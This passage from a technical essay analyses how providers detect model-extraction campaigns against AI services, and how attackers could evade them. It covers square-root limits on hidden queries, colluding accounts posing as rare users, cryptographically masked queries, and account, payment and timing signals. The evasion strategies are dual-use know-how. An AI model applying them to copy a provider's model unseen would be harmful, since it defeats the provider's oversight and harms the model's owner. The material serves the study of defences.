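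The first part depends only on how often the attacker asks useful questions. D_useful measures how the attacker's useful questions differ from users' useful questions, and D_other does the same for the rest. Both are zero if the attacker draws from users' own questions within each set. The first part grows as Q(S) rises above *p*, so the attacker should set it to *c* and no higher. The least detectable campaign is therefore

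Q* = c·P_b(· | S) + (1 − c)·P_b(· | not S),

where P_b(· | S) is the distribution of users' useful queries. Its relative entropy per query is

d(c‖p) = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln[(1 − c)/(1 − p)].

The campaign consists entirely of real prompts, with the useful ones over-represented. Questions from a dataset disguised as users' messages are easier to detect, because any remaining difference in style or subject makes D_useful positive. However, in Khilar's tests, a small student model learned much less from the least detectable campaign than from a dataset.

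Khilar measured *p* for mathematics in the WildChat conversations and found that 1.48% of legitimate queries fell in the useful set. The table applies the formula to an account the provider is already watching, with α = 1%. The last column counts the useful queries the account has sent by the expected time of detection, beyond the 1.48% that any user would send.

| Useful share of queries, c | Relative entropy per query | Expected queries before detection | Extra useful queries by then |
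|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.42 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.110 | 42 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.0263 | 175 | 6 |
| 3% | 0.0061 | 750 | 11 |
| 2% | 0.00084 | 5,500 | 29 |

An account that asks useful questions half the time is detected almost immediately, while one that asks them 2% of the time lasts for about 5,500 queries. The cautious account asks more useful questions in total before it is detected, but very slowly.

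### The square-root law

The pattern in the table's last column has a simple general form. Suppose that a campaign sends *n* queries in all, of which *m* are useful ones beyond the *pn* that legitimate users would send, so that c = p + m/n. At c = p, both d(c‖p) and its slope are zero, and its second derivative is 1/[p(1 − p)]. For *c* close to *p*, then,

d(c‖p) ≈ (c − p)²/[2p(1 − p)].

Multiplying by *n* gives a total relative entropy of about m²/[2p(1 − p)n]. The campaign can expect to last for all *n* queries if this total stays below ln(1/α), which means that

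m ≤ √[2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α)].

Khilar applies this to a campaign of 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, or 19,680 in total. Legitimate users would include about 291 useful queries in that many. The attacker can add

√(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605) ≈ 51.

This agrees with Khilar's figure. Using the exact expression for d(c‖p) instead of the approximation raises it only to about 53.

The number of extra useful queries an attacker can hide grows with the square root of the traffic, so quadrupling the traffic only doubles that number. Bash and colleagues found the same relationship in radio, where a sender hides a signal in background noise from a listener they call the warden. Relative entropy rises with the square of the signal's power, so the sender must transmit more faintly the longer the message lasts, and about √*n* bits get through in *n* uses of the channel. A sender who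 tries to go substantially faster is either caught or sends a message that the recipient cannot reliably decode.

For model extraction, the law limits only the extra useful queries. A campaign that keeps to users' own mix of subjects can collect mathematics answers indefinitely, but mathematics makes up 1.48% of that mix, so the campaign has to send about 68 queries for each answer. An attacker who wants a general assistant needs hardly any extra queries, because nearly everything users ask is useful for that purpose and *p* is close to 1.

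### Known accounts, known rates and identical users

The limit of about 51 extra queries assumes that the provider knows which accounts to watch and exactly how often legitimate users ask useful questions. It also assumes that all users draw their questions independently from the same distribution. These assumptions all favor the provider, so a real monitor would let more extra queries through.

If the monitor doesn't know which accounts to watch, the campaign can hide its extra queries among everyone else's. Khilar spread the 1,640 weekly queries over 50 accounts, about 33 each. If a provider could see only the combined traffic of 100,000 such accounts, *n* would be about 39 million over twelve weeks, and the formula would give a limit of roughly 2,300 extra useful queries instead of 51.

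Uncertainty about the legitimate rate is worse, because the square-root law can then fail altogether. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the provider knows only a range of possible legitimate distributions, D must be the relative entropy to whichever one is closest to the campaign. Suppose the true rate is 1.48%, but the provider knows only that it is between 1.48% and 1.98%. A campaign with a rate of 1.98% could then be ordinary traffic, so D is zero. The attacker can add half a percent of all queries, or 98 in twelve weeks and 426 in a year, compared with about 107 in a year under the square-root law.

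Research on covert radio has found the same weakness. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) cites an earlier result that when a warden does not know the noise level, the sender can exceed the square-root law and communicate covertly at a rate that approaches a constant above zero. That result assumed the worst possible noise level for the warden, and the 2016 paper gets significantly different results when it accounts for how probable each level is. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) also lists the warden's uncertainty about the channel among the conditions that can permit a steady covert rate. A provider can reduce its uncertainty by measuring its legitimate traffic carefully, but that traffic changes as users' interests change.

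Three queries were enough to expose an account in the table because the table is based on the assumption that users are alike. Under this assumption, someone who asks 33 questions a week should ask a mathematical one about every other week, so an account that devotes half its questions to mathematics looks very unusual. But many real users never ask about mathematics, and a few ask about little else. Khilar found that 0.25% of legitimate accounts asked about the campaign's subject in a given week, which would be 250 innocent accounts in a population of 100,000.

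A colluding account can pose as one of these users. If its questions match theirs, the law-matching argument applies to single accounts, with these users' 0.25% share of legitimate accounts in place of π. A monitor that flags at most 0.1% of legitimate accounts can then flag at most 40% of the posing accounts, and at 0.01% the limit falls to 4%. A monitor that may flag more legitimate accounts could catch every posing account, but it would also flag all 250 innocent users.

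The monitor can still notice that there are too many mathematics users. Let *A* be the number of accounts and *q* the share of legitimate accounts that are of this type. Without a campaign, the number of such accounts in a week has mean Aq and variance Aq(1 − q). If *K* colluding accounts take the place of ordinary ones, the mean rises by K(1 − q). For a bell curve, the relative entropy caused by such a shift is the square of the shift divided by twice the variance, which here is K²(1 − q)/(2Aq) per week. Setting *w* weeks' worth equal to ln(1/α) gives Khilar's result for the number of accounts that can hide:

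K* ≈ √{2Aq ln(1/α)/[w(1 − q)]}.

With 100,000 accounts, q = 0.25%, α = 1% and twelve weeks, K* is about 14. This is plausible because the weekly count has a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of about 16.

Each of the fourteen accounts can ask far more useful questions than the earlier limit allowed. If each sends 33 queries a week and half are mathematical, together they collect almost 2,800 useful answers in twelve weeks. If the same monitor had known which accounts to watch and all users had been alike, it would have allowed 51 useful queries beyond the usual 291.

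Khilar points out that the number of colluding accounts that could go undetected is as low as 14 only because mathematics users are rare in WildChat. If they made up 5% of accounts, the number would be about 64. It also grows with the square root of the population, so it would be ten times as large on a service with 100 times as many accounts. The formula assumes that legitimate users arrive independently of one another. When a homework deadline brings in hundreds of students in the same week, the legitimate count varies by far more than 16, so more colluding accounts can go undetected.

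## The cryptographic argument that some copying must escape any efficient monitor

The limits in the previous section hold even against a monitor with unlimited computing power, but they help an attacker only if the campaign's queries closely follow the distribution of users' queries. For some models, cryptography allows the attacker's queries to have a very different distribution, provided that no monitor could detect the difference in a feasible time. Similarly, an encrypted message is not random, but nobody without the key can tell it from random characters in a feasible time.

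*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) used this idea to hide what a learner is doing. Their example is a biologist whose experiments anyone can watch. She wants to find out which molecules bind to a protein without letting onlookers find out too, or even guess which molecular features she suspects. Canetti and Karchmer noted that the same methods would get past services that monitor queries for extraction, and cited PRADA as one of the defences at risk.

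Their results concern efficient observers, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

### Random examples and chosen questions

Learning theorists distinguish two ways a learner can get information about an unknown function. It can receive random examples, which are inputs drawn from a fixed distribution with the function's value on each, or it can make membership queries, which ask for the function's value on any input it chooses. An API allows membership queries, since clients write their own inputs.

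Parity functions show how much the choice of inputs can matter. A parity function looks at certain positions in a string of bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. If a model takes four-bit strings and its secret positions are the first and third, it returns 1 for 0111 and 0 for 1010. A learner with membership queries can send 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, and the answers 1, 0, 1, 0 show which positions are secret. Random examples also work, because each one gives a linear equation in the unknown bits. A few more than *n* examples are usually enough to solve for all *n* bits by eliminating one unknown at a time.

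The picture changes if the model sometimes answers wrongly. Let *k* be the string that marks the secret positions, ⟨k, x⟩ the parity of *x* at those positions, and ⊕ addition in which 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The learner now sees

(x, ⟨k, x⟩ ⊕ e), where e = 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise.

Recovering *k* from random examples of this kind is called learning parity with noise, or LPN. Elimination fails because it adds equations together, and their errors accumulate. With n = 1,000 bits and μ = 1/√n, or about 3%, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is about one in 90 trillion. A learner with membership queries avoids this problem by sending each single-bit question several times and taking the majority answer.

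Nobody has proved that LPN is hard, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is itself unproven. The evidence that LPN is hard is a long record of failed attempts to solve it quickly. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found an algorithm only slightly faster than exponential. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still takes the hardness of LPN as a standard assumption.

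### Masking a question

Single-bit questions are a poor way to steal a parity function unnoticed, because they look odd and anyone watching can read the secret from the answers. As far as Canetti and Karchmer knew, every earlier algorithm that depended on membership queries also revealed the function to an observer.

Their learner hides each question under a mask. It first sends *n* random strings and records the answers. It then secretly picks a few of those strings, adds them together bit by bit, and flips a few bits of the total at random. Finally it adds the question *q* that it really wants to ask. If X is the matrix whose columns are the random strings, *s* marks the ones it picked and *e* marks the flipped bits, the learner sends

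q̂ = Xs ⊕ e ⊕ q.

To decode the model's answer, it adds the recorded answers for the strings it picked. This cancels the contribution of those strings, because the parity of a sum is the sum of the parities.

In the four-bit model, suppose the learner wants to ask 1000, to see whether the first position matters. It has already sent 0111 and 1101 and received a 1 for each. It adds them to get 1010, flips the second bit to get 1110, and adds 1000 to get 0110. It sends 0110, and the model returns 1. The two recorded answers add up to 0, so the decoded answer is 1, and the first position does matter. If the learner had instead flipped the third bit, which is one of the secret positions, the decoded answer would have been wrong.

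An observer could try every combination of strings and flips with four bits, but there are far too many with a thousand. The mask Xs ⊕ e is an LPN problem, with *s* as the secret and *e* as the noise, so telling it from a random string is as hard as solving LPN. Adding *q* to a mask that looks random gives a result that also looks random.

Masking makes the answers much less reliable. In Canetti and Karchmer's simplest construction, each position of *k*, *s* and *e* contains a 1 with probability 1/√n. The flipped bits then overlap the secret positions about once on average, and an odd number of overlaps spoils the answer. Errors in the recorded answers can also spoil it. For long inputs, the decoded answer is right only about 51% of the time. To be 99% sure of a single bit, the learner has to repeat each question roughly 16,000 times under fresh masks and take a majority vote.

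Canetti and Karchmer extended the method to decision trees, which classify an input by asking yes-or-no questions about its features, with each answer determining the next question. A reasonably small tree is close to a weighted combination of parities that each involve only a few features. If the tree's output f(x) is written as 1 or −1, the weight of the parity marked by *k* is

f̂(k) = E[f(x) · (−1)^⟨k, x⟩],

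the average agreement between the tree and that parity over random inputs. The learner cannot decode individual answers in this case, but it can estimate the large weights by pooling many of them. The flipped bits weaken the signal from parities with many features. If the mask flips each bit with 10% probability, the signal shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per feature, to about a tenth for ten features and to about a hundred-thousandth for fifty. The method therefore finds only parities on a number of features proportional to log *n*, which is enough to approximate the tree.

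The result for trees needs a stronger assumption, called subexponential LPN. Roughly, the assumption is that for some fixed *c* below 1, no algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows like 2 to the power *n*ᶜ. The algorithm of Blum and colleagues takes longer than that on large inputs, so it does not contradict the assumption.

### What it means for the observer to learn nothing

An observer who sees all the queries and answers obviously learns something, if only the answers. Canetti and Karchmer therefore compare the real record with a fake one. They require an efficient program, the simulator, that produces a fake record of queries and answers without knowing what the learner is after. The simulator gets some random examples of the function and the number of queries to produce, and it may not choose inputs of its own to ask about. The learning is covert if, for every efficient observer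 D,

|Pr[D(real record) = 1] − Pr[D(fake record) = 1]| is negligible,

meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in *n*. Anything an observer could work out from the real record, it could then have worked out from random examples.

Unlike most eavesdroppers, a provider already knows the function. This doesn't help it tell the records apart, because the definition requires them to be indistinguishable even to an observer who chose the function in advance.

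Suppose that a service's legitimate clients send random inputs. An efficient monitor's detection rate is then almost equal to its false-alarm rate. A monitor with unlimited time could still find the masked queries by exhaustive search, because only a tiny fraction of all strings can be written as a sum of a few strings from X with a few bits flipped. For the same reason, the total variation distance between the legitimate and extraction records may be close to 1.

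### Karchmer's theorem

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, turned this into a theorem about monitors in general. An observational defence tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. It is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches clients who are extracting the model and prevents them from copying it. A useful defence needs both properties, since blocking everybody is enough for soundness and blocking nobody is enough for completeness.

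By the theorem, if subexponential LPN is hard, no efficient observational defence can satisfy even a basic form of completeness and also be sound for models computable by polynomial-size decision trees.

The argument follows from the definition of covert learning. A complete defence has to serve a client who sends random inputs. If it stopped a covert learner noticeably more often than that client, anyone could use it to tell masked queries from random ones, and so solve a problem assumed to be too hard to solve efficiently. The defence must therefore serve the covert learner, who then learns a good approximation of the tree. This holds for any efficient defence, however clever, and the learner doesn't need to know how the defence works or adjust its queries in response.

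### When a monitor does protect the model

Karchmer also gave a simple argument that a monitor can prevent efficient copying if it confines every client to queries that really are distributed like random examples, and if no efficient algorithm can learn the model from such examples. If an efficient client could still copy the model, anyone with random examples could run that client's algorithm on them and learn the model, which contradicts the second assumption.

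The argument tolerates a monitor that is slightly loose. If a client makes *m* queries, then

Pr(client copies the model) ≤ Pr(the best efficient learner succeeds with *m* random examples) + TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the client's record of queries and answers and a record of *m* random examples. A provider that keeps TV below 0.01 gives the client at most one extra percentage point of success. Noisy parity is the clearest case. A client who receives answers on random thousand-bit strings, and cannot choose the strings, has no feasible way to find the secret if LPN is hard. Each answer is still correct 97% of the time, so an honest client gets what it paid for.

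Karchmer's theorem rules out any efficient observational defence for decision trees, even though they seem to qualify for this protection too, since researchers believe that they are hard to learn from random examples. An efficient monitor cannot confine clients to random examples by inspecting their queries, because masked queries pass every check that random ones do. A provider could instead enforce the restriction by, for instance, drawing the inputs itself or accepting them only from a sensor it controls. That might suit a few industrial services, but not a chatbot, whose customers need to write their own questions.

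Inspection may still work for models that can be learned from chosen queries, if nobody knows how to mask those queries. There could be many such models. Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Quantum Learning*, observed that few new covert learning algorithms had appeared since 2021, and suggested that the strict definition of covert learning and the need for hardness assumptions might explain this. If a monitor can spot the known chosen-query attacks on a model with no known masking method, the attacker is left with random examples, from which the model is hard to learn. But the provider would be relying on nobody finding a way to mask the queries, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof.

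The protection also requires average-case hardness, meaning that typical decision trees must be hard to learn, not just some of them. Otherwise the provider's own tree might be an easy one. This requirement is awkward for machine learning because most commercial models were trained on examples, so an efficient procedure has already learned most of their behavior from data of that kind. The provider may have had far more data and computing power than the attacker, but needing more of both does not make copying infeasible in the cryptographic sense.

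Many models, such as logistic regression, are easy to learn from random examples. Almost any inputs to a logistic regression model will supply the equations that Tramèr and colleagues solved. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) examined a defence aimed at attackers who choose their inputs and found that it failed against passive learning. Covert learning is trivial for these models, as Canetti and Karchmer acknowledge, because an attacker can send random inputs and has no chosen queries to disguise.

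### How much of this applies to language models

Liu and Moitra (2024) show in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* that an algorithm that chooses its prompts can efficiently copy some simplified language models. They treat a model as a probability distribution over texts of length T. For each way of splitting a text in two, they make a table of Pr(f | h), the probability that the beginning *h* continues with the ending *f*. The model has rank S if none of these tables has a rank above S, so S numbers are enough to summarise how any beginning affects what follows. Their algorithm chooses beginnings, collects random continuations, and learns any such model to within a small error. The number of prompts and the running time are polynomial in S, T, the vocabulary size and the inverse of the error.

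Low-rank models include hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol from each. Some hidden Markov models can encode noisy parities, so they are probably hard to learn from random text. They can be learned from chosen prompts, however, and covert learning needs this combination. Liu and Moitra were not trying to hide their prompts, and whether a version of their algorithm could do so is an open question.

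*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for models whose logits, the raw scores they give to each possible next word, approximately fit a low-rank table. The paper presents this class as a reasonable approximation of modern language models. But its learning algorithm can query the logits directly, whereas a chat service normally returns only text. This paper, too, does not address concealment.

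A more basic problem with applying Karchmer's theorem to a chatbot is that its benign clients send ordinary language. Canetti and Karchmer's masked queries look like uniformly random bit strings, which would be more conspicuous on a chatbot than the questions they replaced. Karchmer extended covert learning to some distributions in which bits are biased but independent, though only for functions that depend on about log *n* of their inputs. Words in a sentence are far from independent. Nobody has shown how to use LPN to disguise a chosen question as a plausible user message, and a proof that every efficient monitor must fail on a real chatbot would need something similar. There is also no proof that an efficient monitor can succeed, since that would require showing that the chatbot is hard to learn from ordinary conversations.

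The experiments suggest that much of what an attacker wants is not hard to learn in this sense. In the Knockoff Nets study, randomly chosen photographs worked almost as well as adaptively chosen ones for copying the everyday-objects model. Khilar found that the small language model that only had to learn the answer format gained as much from natural-looking prompts as from a mathematics dataset, though learning a format is the easiest kind of transfer.

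Parity is also unusually hard to copy approximately, because any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A copy that gets the function slightly wrong therefore does no better than guessing. By contrast, a model trained on a chatbot's answers improves gradually, and an attacker can profit from a good but imperfect copy. Some of a chatbot's abilities might still behave more like parity, such as a rule that affects its answers only on rare combinations of inputs. Those abilities could be too hard to learn from queries even if ordinary answers were enough to copy the rest.

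Even where Karchmer's theorem applies, the definition of covert learning doesn't require hiding the number of queries, because the simulator is given that number. For a thousand-bit parity, Canetti and Karchmer's algorithm can send 2,000 queries per round, so 16,000 rounds would take 32 million. A learner that didn't hide its purpose would need a few thousand. A provider could stop this algorithm without inspecting any queries by limiting each client to 100,000, but that would also block legitimate clients who needed more. The algorithm was a proof of principle, and a better one might need far fewer queries.

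## The view that volume, coverage, accounts and timing can do what wording cannot

The limits in the last two sections apply to a monitor that sees only queries and answers. Training a useful student model takes thousands of answers or more, and someone has to pay for them, open the accounts, and write software that sends the requests and stores the replies. Even if every question matches what a real user would ask, this activity may not look like that of real users. For example, many accounts may share a credit card, or some may wait for other accounts' answers before sending their own questions, which unrelated users would not do.

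Anthropic attributed the campaigns described in its February post to particular companies using network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (the data that accompany a request besides its text).

### Volume

Suppose that a campaign needs 100,000 exchanges in 30 days and divides them equally among its accounts.

| Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per week | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2,333 | 333 |
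| 1,000 | 100 | 23 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.33 |

Typical users in Khilar's WildChat experiments sent about 33 queries a week. Each of the ten accounts sends about 70 times that many, while each of the thousand accounts already sends fewer. Splitting the queries among about 700 accounts would match the typical rate. Khilar's monitor would not examine any of the ten thousand accounts, because it skips users with fewer than ten queries in a week.

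Customers who connect their own programs through an API send far more. Khilar also studied logs from Chutes, a public platform that runs AI models for its customers, and classed accounts that sent 10 to 30 requests in an hour as light users. Each of the ten accounts in the example needs to send only 14 an hour. Sending requests at that rate day and night for a month would be odd for a person but normal for a program. The busiest accounts on the platform sent up to 410,049 requests in an hour. At that rate, the whole example campaign would take 15 minutes.

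Total traffic is no more revealing. On a service that answers a million queries a day, the campaign adds a third of one percent.

A cap on each account's volume therefore does little to identify a campaign, but it determines how many accounts the campaign needs. Halving the cap doubles that number. The provider then has to work out which low-volume accounts belong to the same campaign.

### Coverage

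A user who sends an ordinary number of queries might still be learning an unusual amount about the model. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, designed a monitor that estimates how much each user has learned. They tested it on decision trees hosted by BigML, a company that sells machine-learning predictions.

In their first method, the monitor does what an attacker would do and trains its own tree on a user's queries and answers. It then tries the tree on a validation set S, a collection of labelled examples from the model's owner. The score depends on entropy, which measures how mixed a set of labels is:

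Entropy(S) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of examples with label *i*. A tree sorts the examples into its leaves, the end points of its chains of questions. The more the tree has learned, the less mixed the labels in each leaf will be. Its information gain is the resulting fall in entropy:

IG(S, T) = Entropy(S) − Σ (|S_l|/|S|) · Entropy(S_l), summed over the leaves *l* of the tree T.

The monitor divides this by the information gain of the owner's tree and calls the resulting percentage the extraction status. Suppose half the validation examples are "approve" and half are "reject", which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The owner's tree separates them perfectly, so its information gain is 1 bit. The tree trained on a user's queries produces two equal leaves, one with 90% approvals and one with 90% rejections. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits and the user's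 extraction status is 53%. The owner chooses the percentage that triggers a warning.

The second method measures how much of the input space a user has explored. For each leaf of the owner's tree, the monitor keeps the smallest box that contains all the user's queries that ended there. Suppose a leaf covers ages 20 to 60 and incomes up to $100,000, and a user's queries there range from age 30 to 50 and from $20,000 to $70,000. The box covers half of each range, so it covers a quarter of the leaf. For each label, the monitor adds up the volumes of the boxes and divides by the total volume the tree assigns to that label. It then weights the results by how common the labels are.

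Both methods can pool the queries of several users. Checking every possible group is impractical, because 100,000 accounts can form about 8 × 10²² groups of five. Kesarwani and colleagues use a greedy search instead. It starts with the user who has learned the most, then repeatedly adds whichever user raises the combined score the most until the group reaches the chosen size.

In one experiment, ten users attacked the same tree at once. After 1,000 queries from each, the extraction status was 28% for a single user, 51% for three users together and 69% for five. This confirms that the monitor can measure joint knowledge. But all ten users were attackers, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. The greedy search always returns the group that knows the most, even if its members are unrelated, so five busy customers could easily score as high as five colluding accounts.

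The conference version of *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* adds results for neural networks, but coverage is harder to measure for a general language model. The box method works because a decision tree gives the same answer everywhere inside a leaf, so someone who has queried two opposite corners knows the answers between them. Two answers from a chatbot reveal much less about the questions in between. Measuring coverage as a fraction also requires a total, and there is no obvious total for everything people can ask a chatbot. A campaign to extract one skill would cover a tiny part of it, as would every ordinary customer, so coverage would do little to tell them apart.

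The first method is easier to adapt. A provider could train a small student model on the answers each account receives and test what it had learned, but doing this for every account, let alone every group of accounts, would be very expensive.

An easier substitute would be to divide a subject into types of question and count how many types each account has asked about. Suppose school mathematics has 500 types and the example campaign picks among them at random. With ten accounts, each would cover all 500, which few customers would do. With a thousand accounts, each would cover about 91, and with ten thousand, about 10. Coverage per account therefore falls as the campaign uses more accounts, just as volume does. Combined coverage doesn't distinguish the campaign either, because any thousand unrelated pupils would also cover the whole syllabus between them.

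### Payment, network and device records

A provider's billing and security records may show which accounts belong together. A shared payment card suggests that one person or company is paying for the accounts, or that one thief has the card number. A shared network address is weaker evidence, because the connection might serve a family, a university or thousands of customers of a privacy service. Matching device records suggest that the accounts use the same machine or copies of the same software setup. Request metadata can be even more specific, and Anthropic used it to trace one campaign's accounts to individual researchers.

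Several links between two accounts are much stronger evidence than one, but chains of links can mislead. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares an address with a third, the first and third may have nothing in common. One busy university address could connect a campaign to hundreds of students. These mistakes matter more when a provider acts on whole groups of accounts. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI bans entire networks of linked accounts.

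Identifying some of a campaign's accounts can help find the rest. In one of Khilar's tests, the monitor started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a shared payment card might reveal in practice. It then searched for other accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction and recovered 96 to 100% of the campaign. The test was generous, because Khilar also supplied the number of accounts in the campaign and set the thresholds using the same weeks the monitor was tested on.

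Attackers can also obtain accounts with no visible links. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns that used home internet connections, disposable e-mail addresses, virtual payment cards and stolen API keys. The payment record behind a stolen key is genuine and belongs to an innocent company.

When the records are clean, the provider has only weaker clues, such as many new accounts that appeared in the same week with the same kind of card. Many honest customers also have new accounts and virtual cards. A provider can ask for proof of identity, as Anthropic does when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve.

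Correctly linking accounts may still reveal little about what they are used for. Anthropic describes tracing one account's logins to network connections shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. The account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. The accounts did share an operator, but each customer was using the model for something different.

### Why a campaign's accounts take turns

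Even if the account records are clean, some program still has to send the requests. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied what a provider can learn from two timestamps per request, when it arrives and when its answer finishes. The method doesn't use wording, payment details or network addresses.

Extraction software usually runs a fixed number of workers, which are processes that each send a request, wait for the whole answer, and then send the next. Code that Khilar calls the dispatcher chooses the account for each request. With eight workers and 40 accounts, at most eight requests can be in progress at once. When an answer finishes, that account goes idle and the worker soon sends a request from another. The accounts take turns, whatever the requests are about, because they share workers.

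Forty unrelated customers do not take turns, since whether one is waiting for an answer has no bearing on the others. The number of busy accounts therefore varies more. To measure this, let Xᵢ be the number of requests that account *i* has in progress at a given moment, and let N be the total for the group. Khilar's occupancy ratio is

R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ).

For independent accounts, the variance of the total equals the sum of the variances, so R is 1. It falls below 1 when accounts take turns and rises above 1 when they tend to be busy together. In the simplest case, one worker alternates between two accounts without pausing. Each account is busy half the time, but the total is always one, so Var(N) and R are both zero.

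Now suppose that each of the eight workers has a request in progress 80% of the time and picks one of the 40 accounts at random. The total has a mean of 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 and a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. Any given worker is busy on any given account 2% of the time, so each account has a variance of 8 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.157. Over 40 accounts, this adds up to 6.27. The ratio is

R = 1.28 / 6.27 ≈ 0.20,

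so the total varies only a fifth as much as it would for independent accounts.

In general, for workers that are busy a fraction *p* of the time and share M accounts at random,

R = (1 − p)/(1 − p/M).

The number of workers cancels out, and R depends mainly on how busy they are. If they were busy only 10% of the time, R would be 0.90, much closer to the value for unrelated customers.

Khilar tested this on a small language model with simulated customers and campaigns. In one run, a campaign that chose among 40 accounts at random had a ratio of 0.096. In another, random groups of 40 simulated customers averaged 1.004, with a standard deviation of 0.046. A busy server can slow everyone's answers at the same time, but this raises the ratio, so it does not make unrelated customers appear to take turns.

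Some dispatchers instead cycle through a list of accounts in order. Accounts next to each other on the list then have overlapping requests, while accounts far apart rarely do. Khilar used these overlaps to reconstruct the order of the list.

The timestamps also show how many workers there are. If each worker waits three seconds for an answer and then pauses for one, it sends a request every four seconds, so a group that sends two requests a second must have 2 × 4 = 8 workers. In two of the runs, Khilar's estimates for workers that were never idle were within about one of the true number, and usually much closer.

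### Finding the rest of a campaign from a few accounts

Khilar's main use of timing starts with some accounts that another alarm has already identified, and an alarm based on wording could supply them. When one of Khilar's wording-based detectors fired, it flagged only 12 to 31% of a campaign's accounts, but at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign.

The method gives every other account three scores, based on whether it tends to be busy when the seed accounts are idle, whether its requests tend to start just after theirs end (or the other way round), and whether it is busy at the same times as they are. To choose between the scores, the method hides each seed account in turn and picks the score that is best at finding the hidden accounts. The provider doesn't need to know which dispatcher the campaign uses.

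Khilar reports the ranking's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The test hid four groups among 742 accounts, and each ranking started from 20% of a group's accounts and used 20 minutes of data. Three of the groups were campaigns with different dispatchers, and their AUCs ranged from 0.92 to 0.98. The fourth was a legitimate company that spread its work over several accounts, and its AUC was 1.00.

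The result held on the Chutes logs, which record real customers' traffic. Khilar had no known campaigns in those logs, so the test used simulated ones, with answer lengths taken from real answers. In three separate hours of traffic, with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts, AUCs for the same four kinds of group ranged from 0.94 to 1.00.

These rankings are strong, but not accurate enough for an investigator to ban every account near the top. With an AUC of 0.95 and 3,000 unrelated accounts, an average of 150 unrelated accounts rank above each campaign account. A few very low-ranked campaign accounts may distort that average, so Khilar also checked the top of the ranking in an earlier run, selecting as many accounts as the campaign contained. For the campaign that chose accounts at random, 28% of the selected accounts were unrelated to the campaign, even though the AUC was 0.97.

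Campaigns were harder to trace when the dispatcher kept using an account for a while before moving on, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.81. Replacing half of the seed accounts with unrelated ones lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.15. The ranking is therefore best used to decide which accounts to examine next.

### Searching without a starting point

A campaign of natural queries may never set off an alarm based on wording, so there may be no seed from which to find the rest of the group. Khilar also tried to find groups by searching all accounts at once for the pattern a dispatcher leaves when it goes through its accounts in order.

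The difficulty is chance. Among thousands of accounts, some will be busy at related times by coincidence, and these coincidences add up to background noise. The noise grows with the square root of the number of accounts N and shrinks with the square root of the observation time T. A group stands out when

T > κ²Nτ/θ²,

where θ is the strength of the group's pattern, τ is roughly how many seconds an account's activity resembles its recent past, and κ corrects for differences between real accounts. Searching twice as many accounts takes twice as long, while a pattern twice as strong needs only a quarter of the time.

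This search failed on the Chutes logs. Khilar had estimated κ at 1.9 from simulations, and the formula predicted that the search would find simulated campaigns among 500 real accounts within 20 to 24 minutes. In the two hours of traffic that Khilar held out for testing, it found none of them within an hour, and it also failed when it covered every account. Real customers behaved less uniformly than simulated ones, and a revised κ of 3.2 made the required time 2.8 times as long.

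The search did find a real group of 46 accounts in the third hour, the one Khilar had used for development. Each account had completed between 183 and 191 requests. If the requests had been assigned at random, the counts would have had a standard deviation of about 14, so a range of eight across 46 accounts is far too narrow to be chance. The timing and the request counts point to a relay that used its accounts in strict rotation. With the revised κ, the formula gives 59 minutes to find this group among 3,014 accounts, and the search found it after 60. Finding the same group among 100,000 accounts would take about 33 hours.

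In one of the test hours, the full search missed a second relay, which had 56 accounts. Khilar then found it by searching only the 867 accounts with moderately heavy use, which reduced the background noise.

More data would not solve every case. Khilar proves that some ways of running a campaign produce the same timestamps as independent customers, so no timing test can detect them.

### Legitimate customers with the same machinery

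The legitimate company in Khilar's experiments used ten accounts to work through a single queue of tasks. Its occupancy ratio was 0.097, almost the same as the 0.096 of the campaign that used the same routing software. No threshold could separate the two, because the timestamps reflect how the software distributes requests and don't show what happens to the answers.

Volume, coverage, account records and timing are ambiguous in the same way. High volume may come from a large customer, a shared card may belong to an employer, and broad coverage may come from someone testing a chatbot before buying it. In Khilar's study of wording, legitimate groups of 3 or 10 accounts that worked through the GSM8K test questions set off the detector in 79 to 80% of weeks, about as often as an extraction campaign did. These signals can show that accounts use the service heavily or share infrastructure, but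 they cannot show why.

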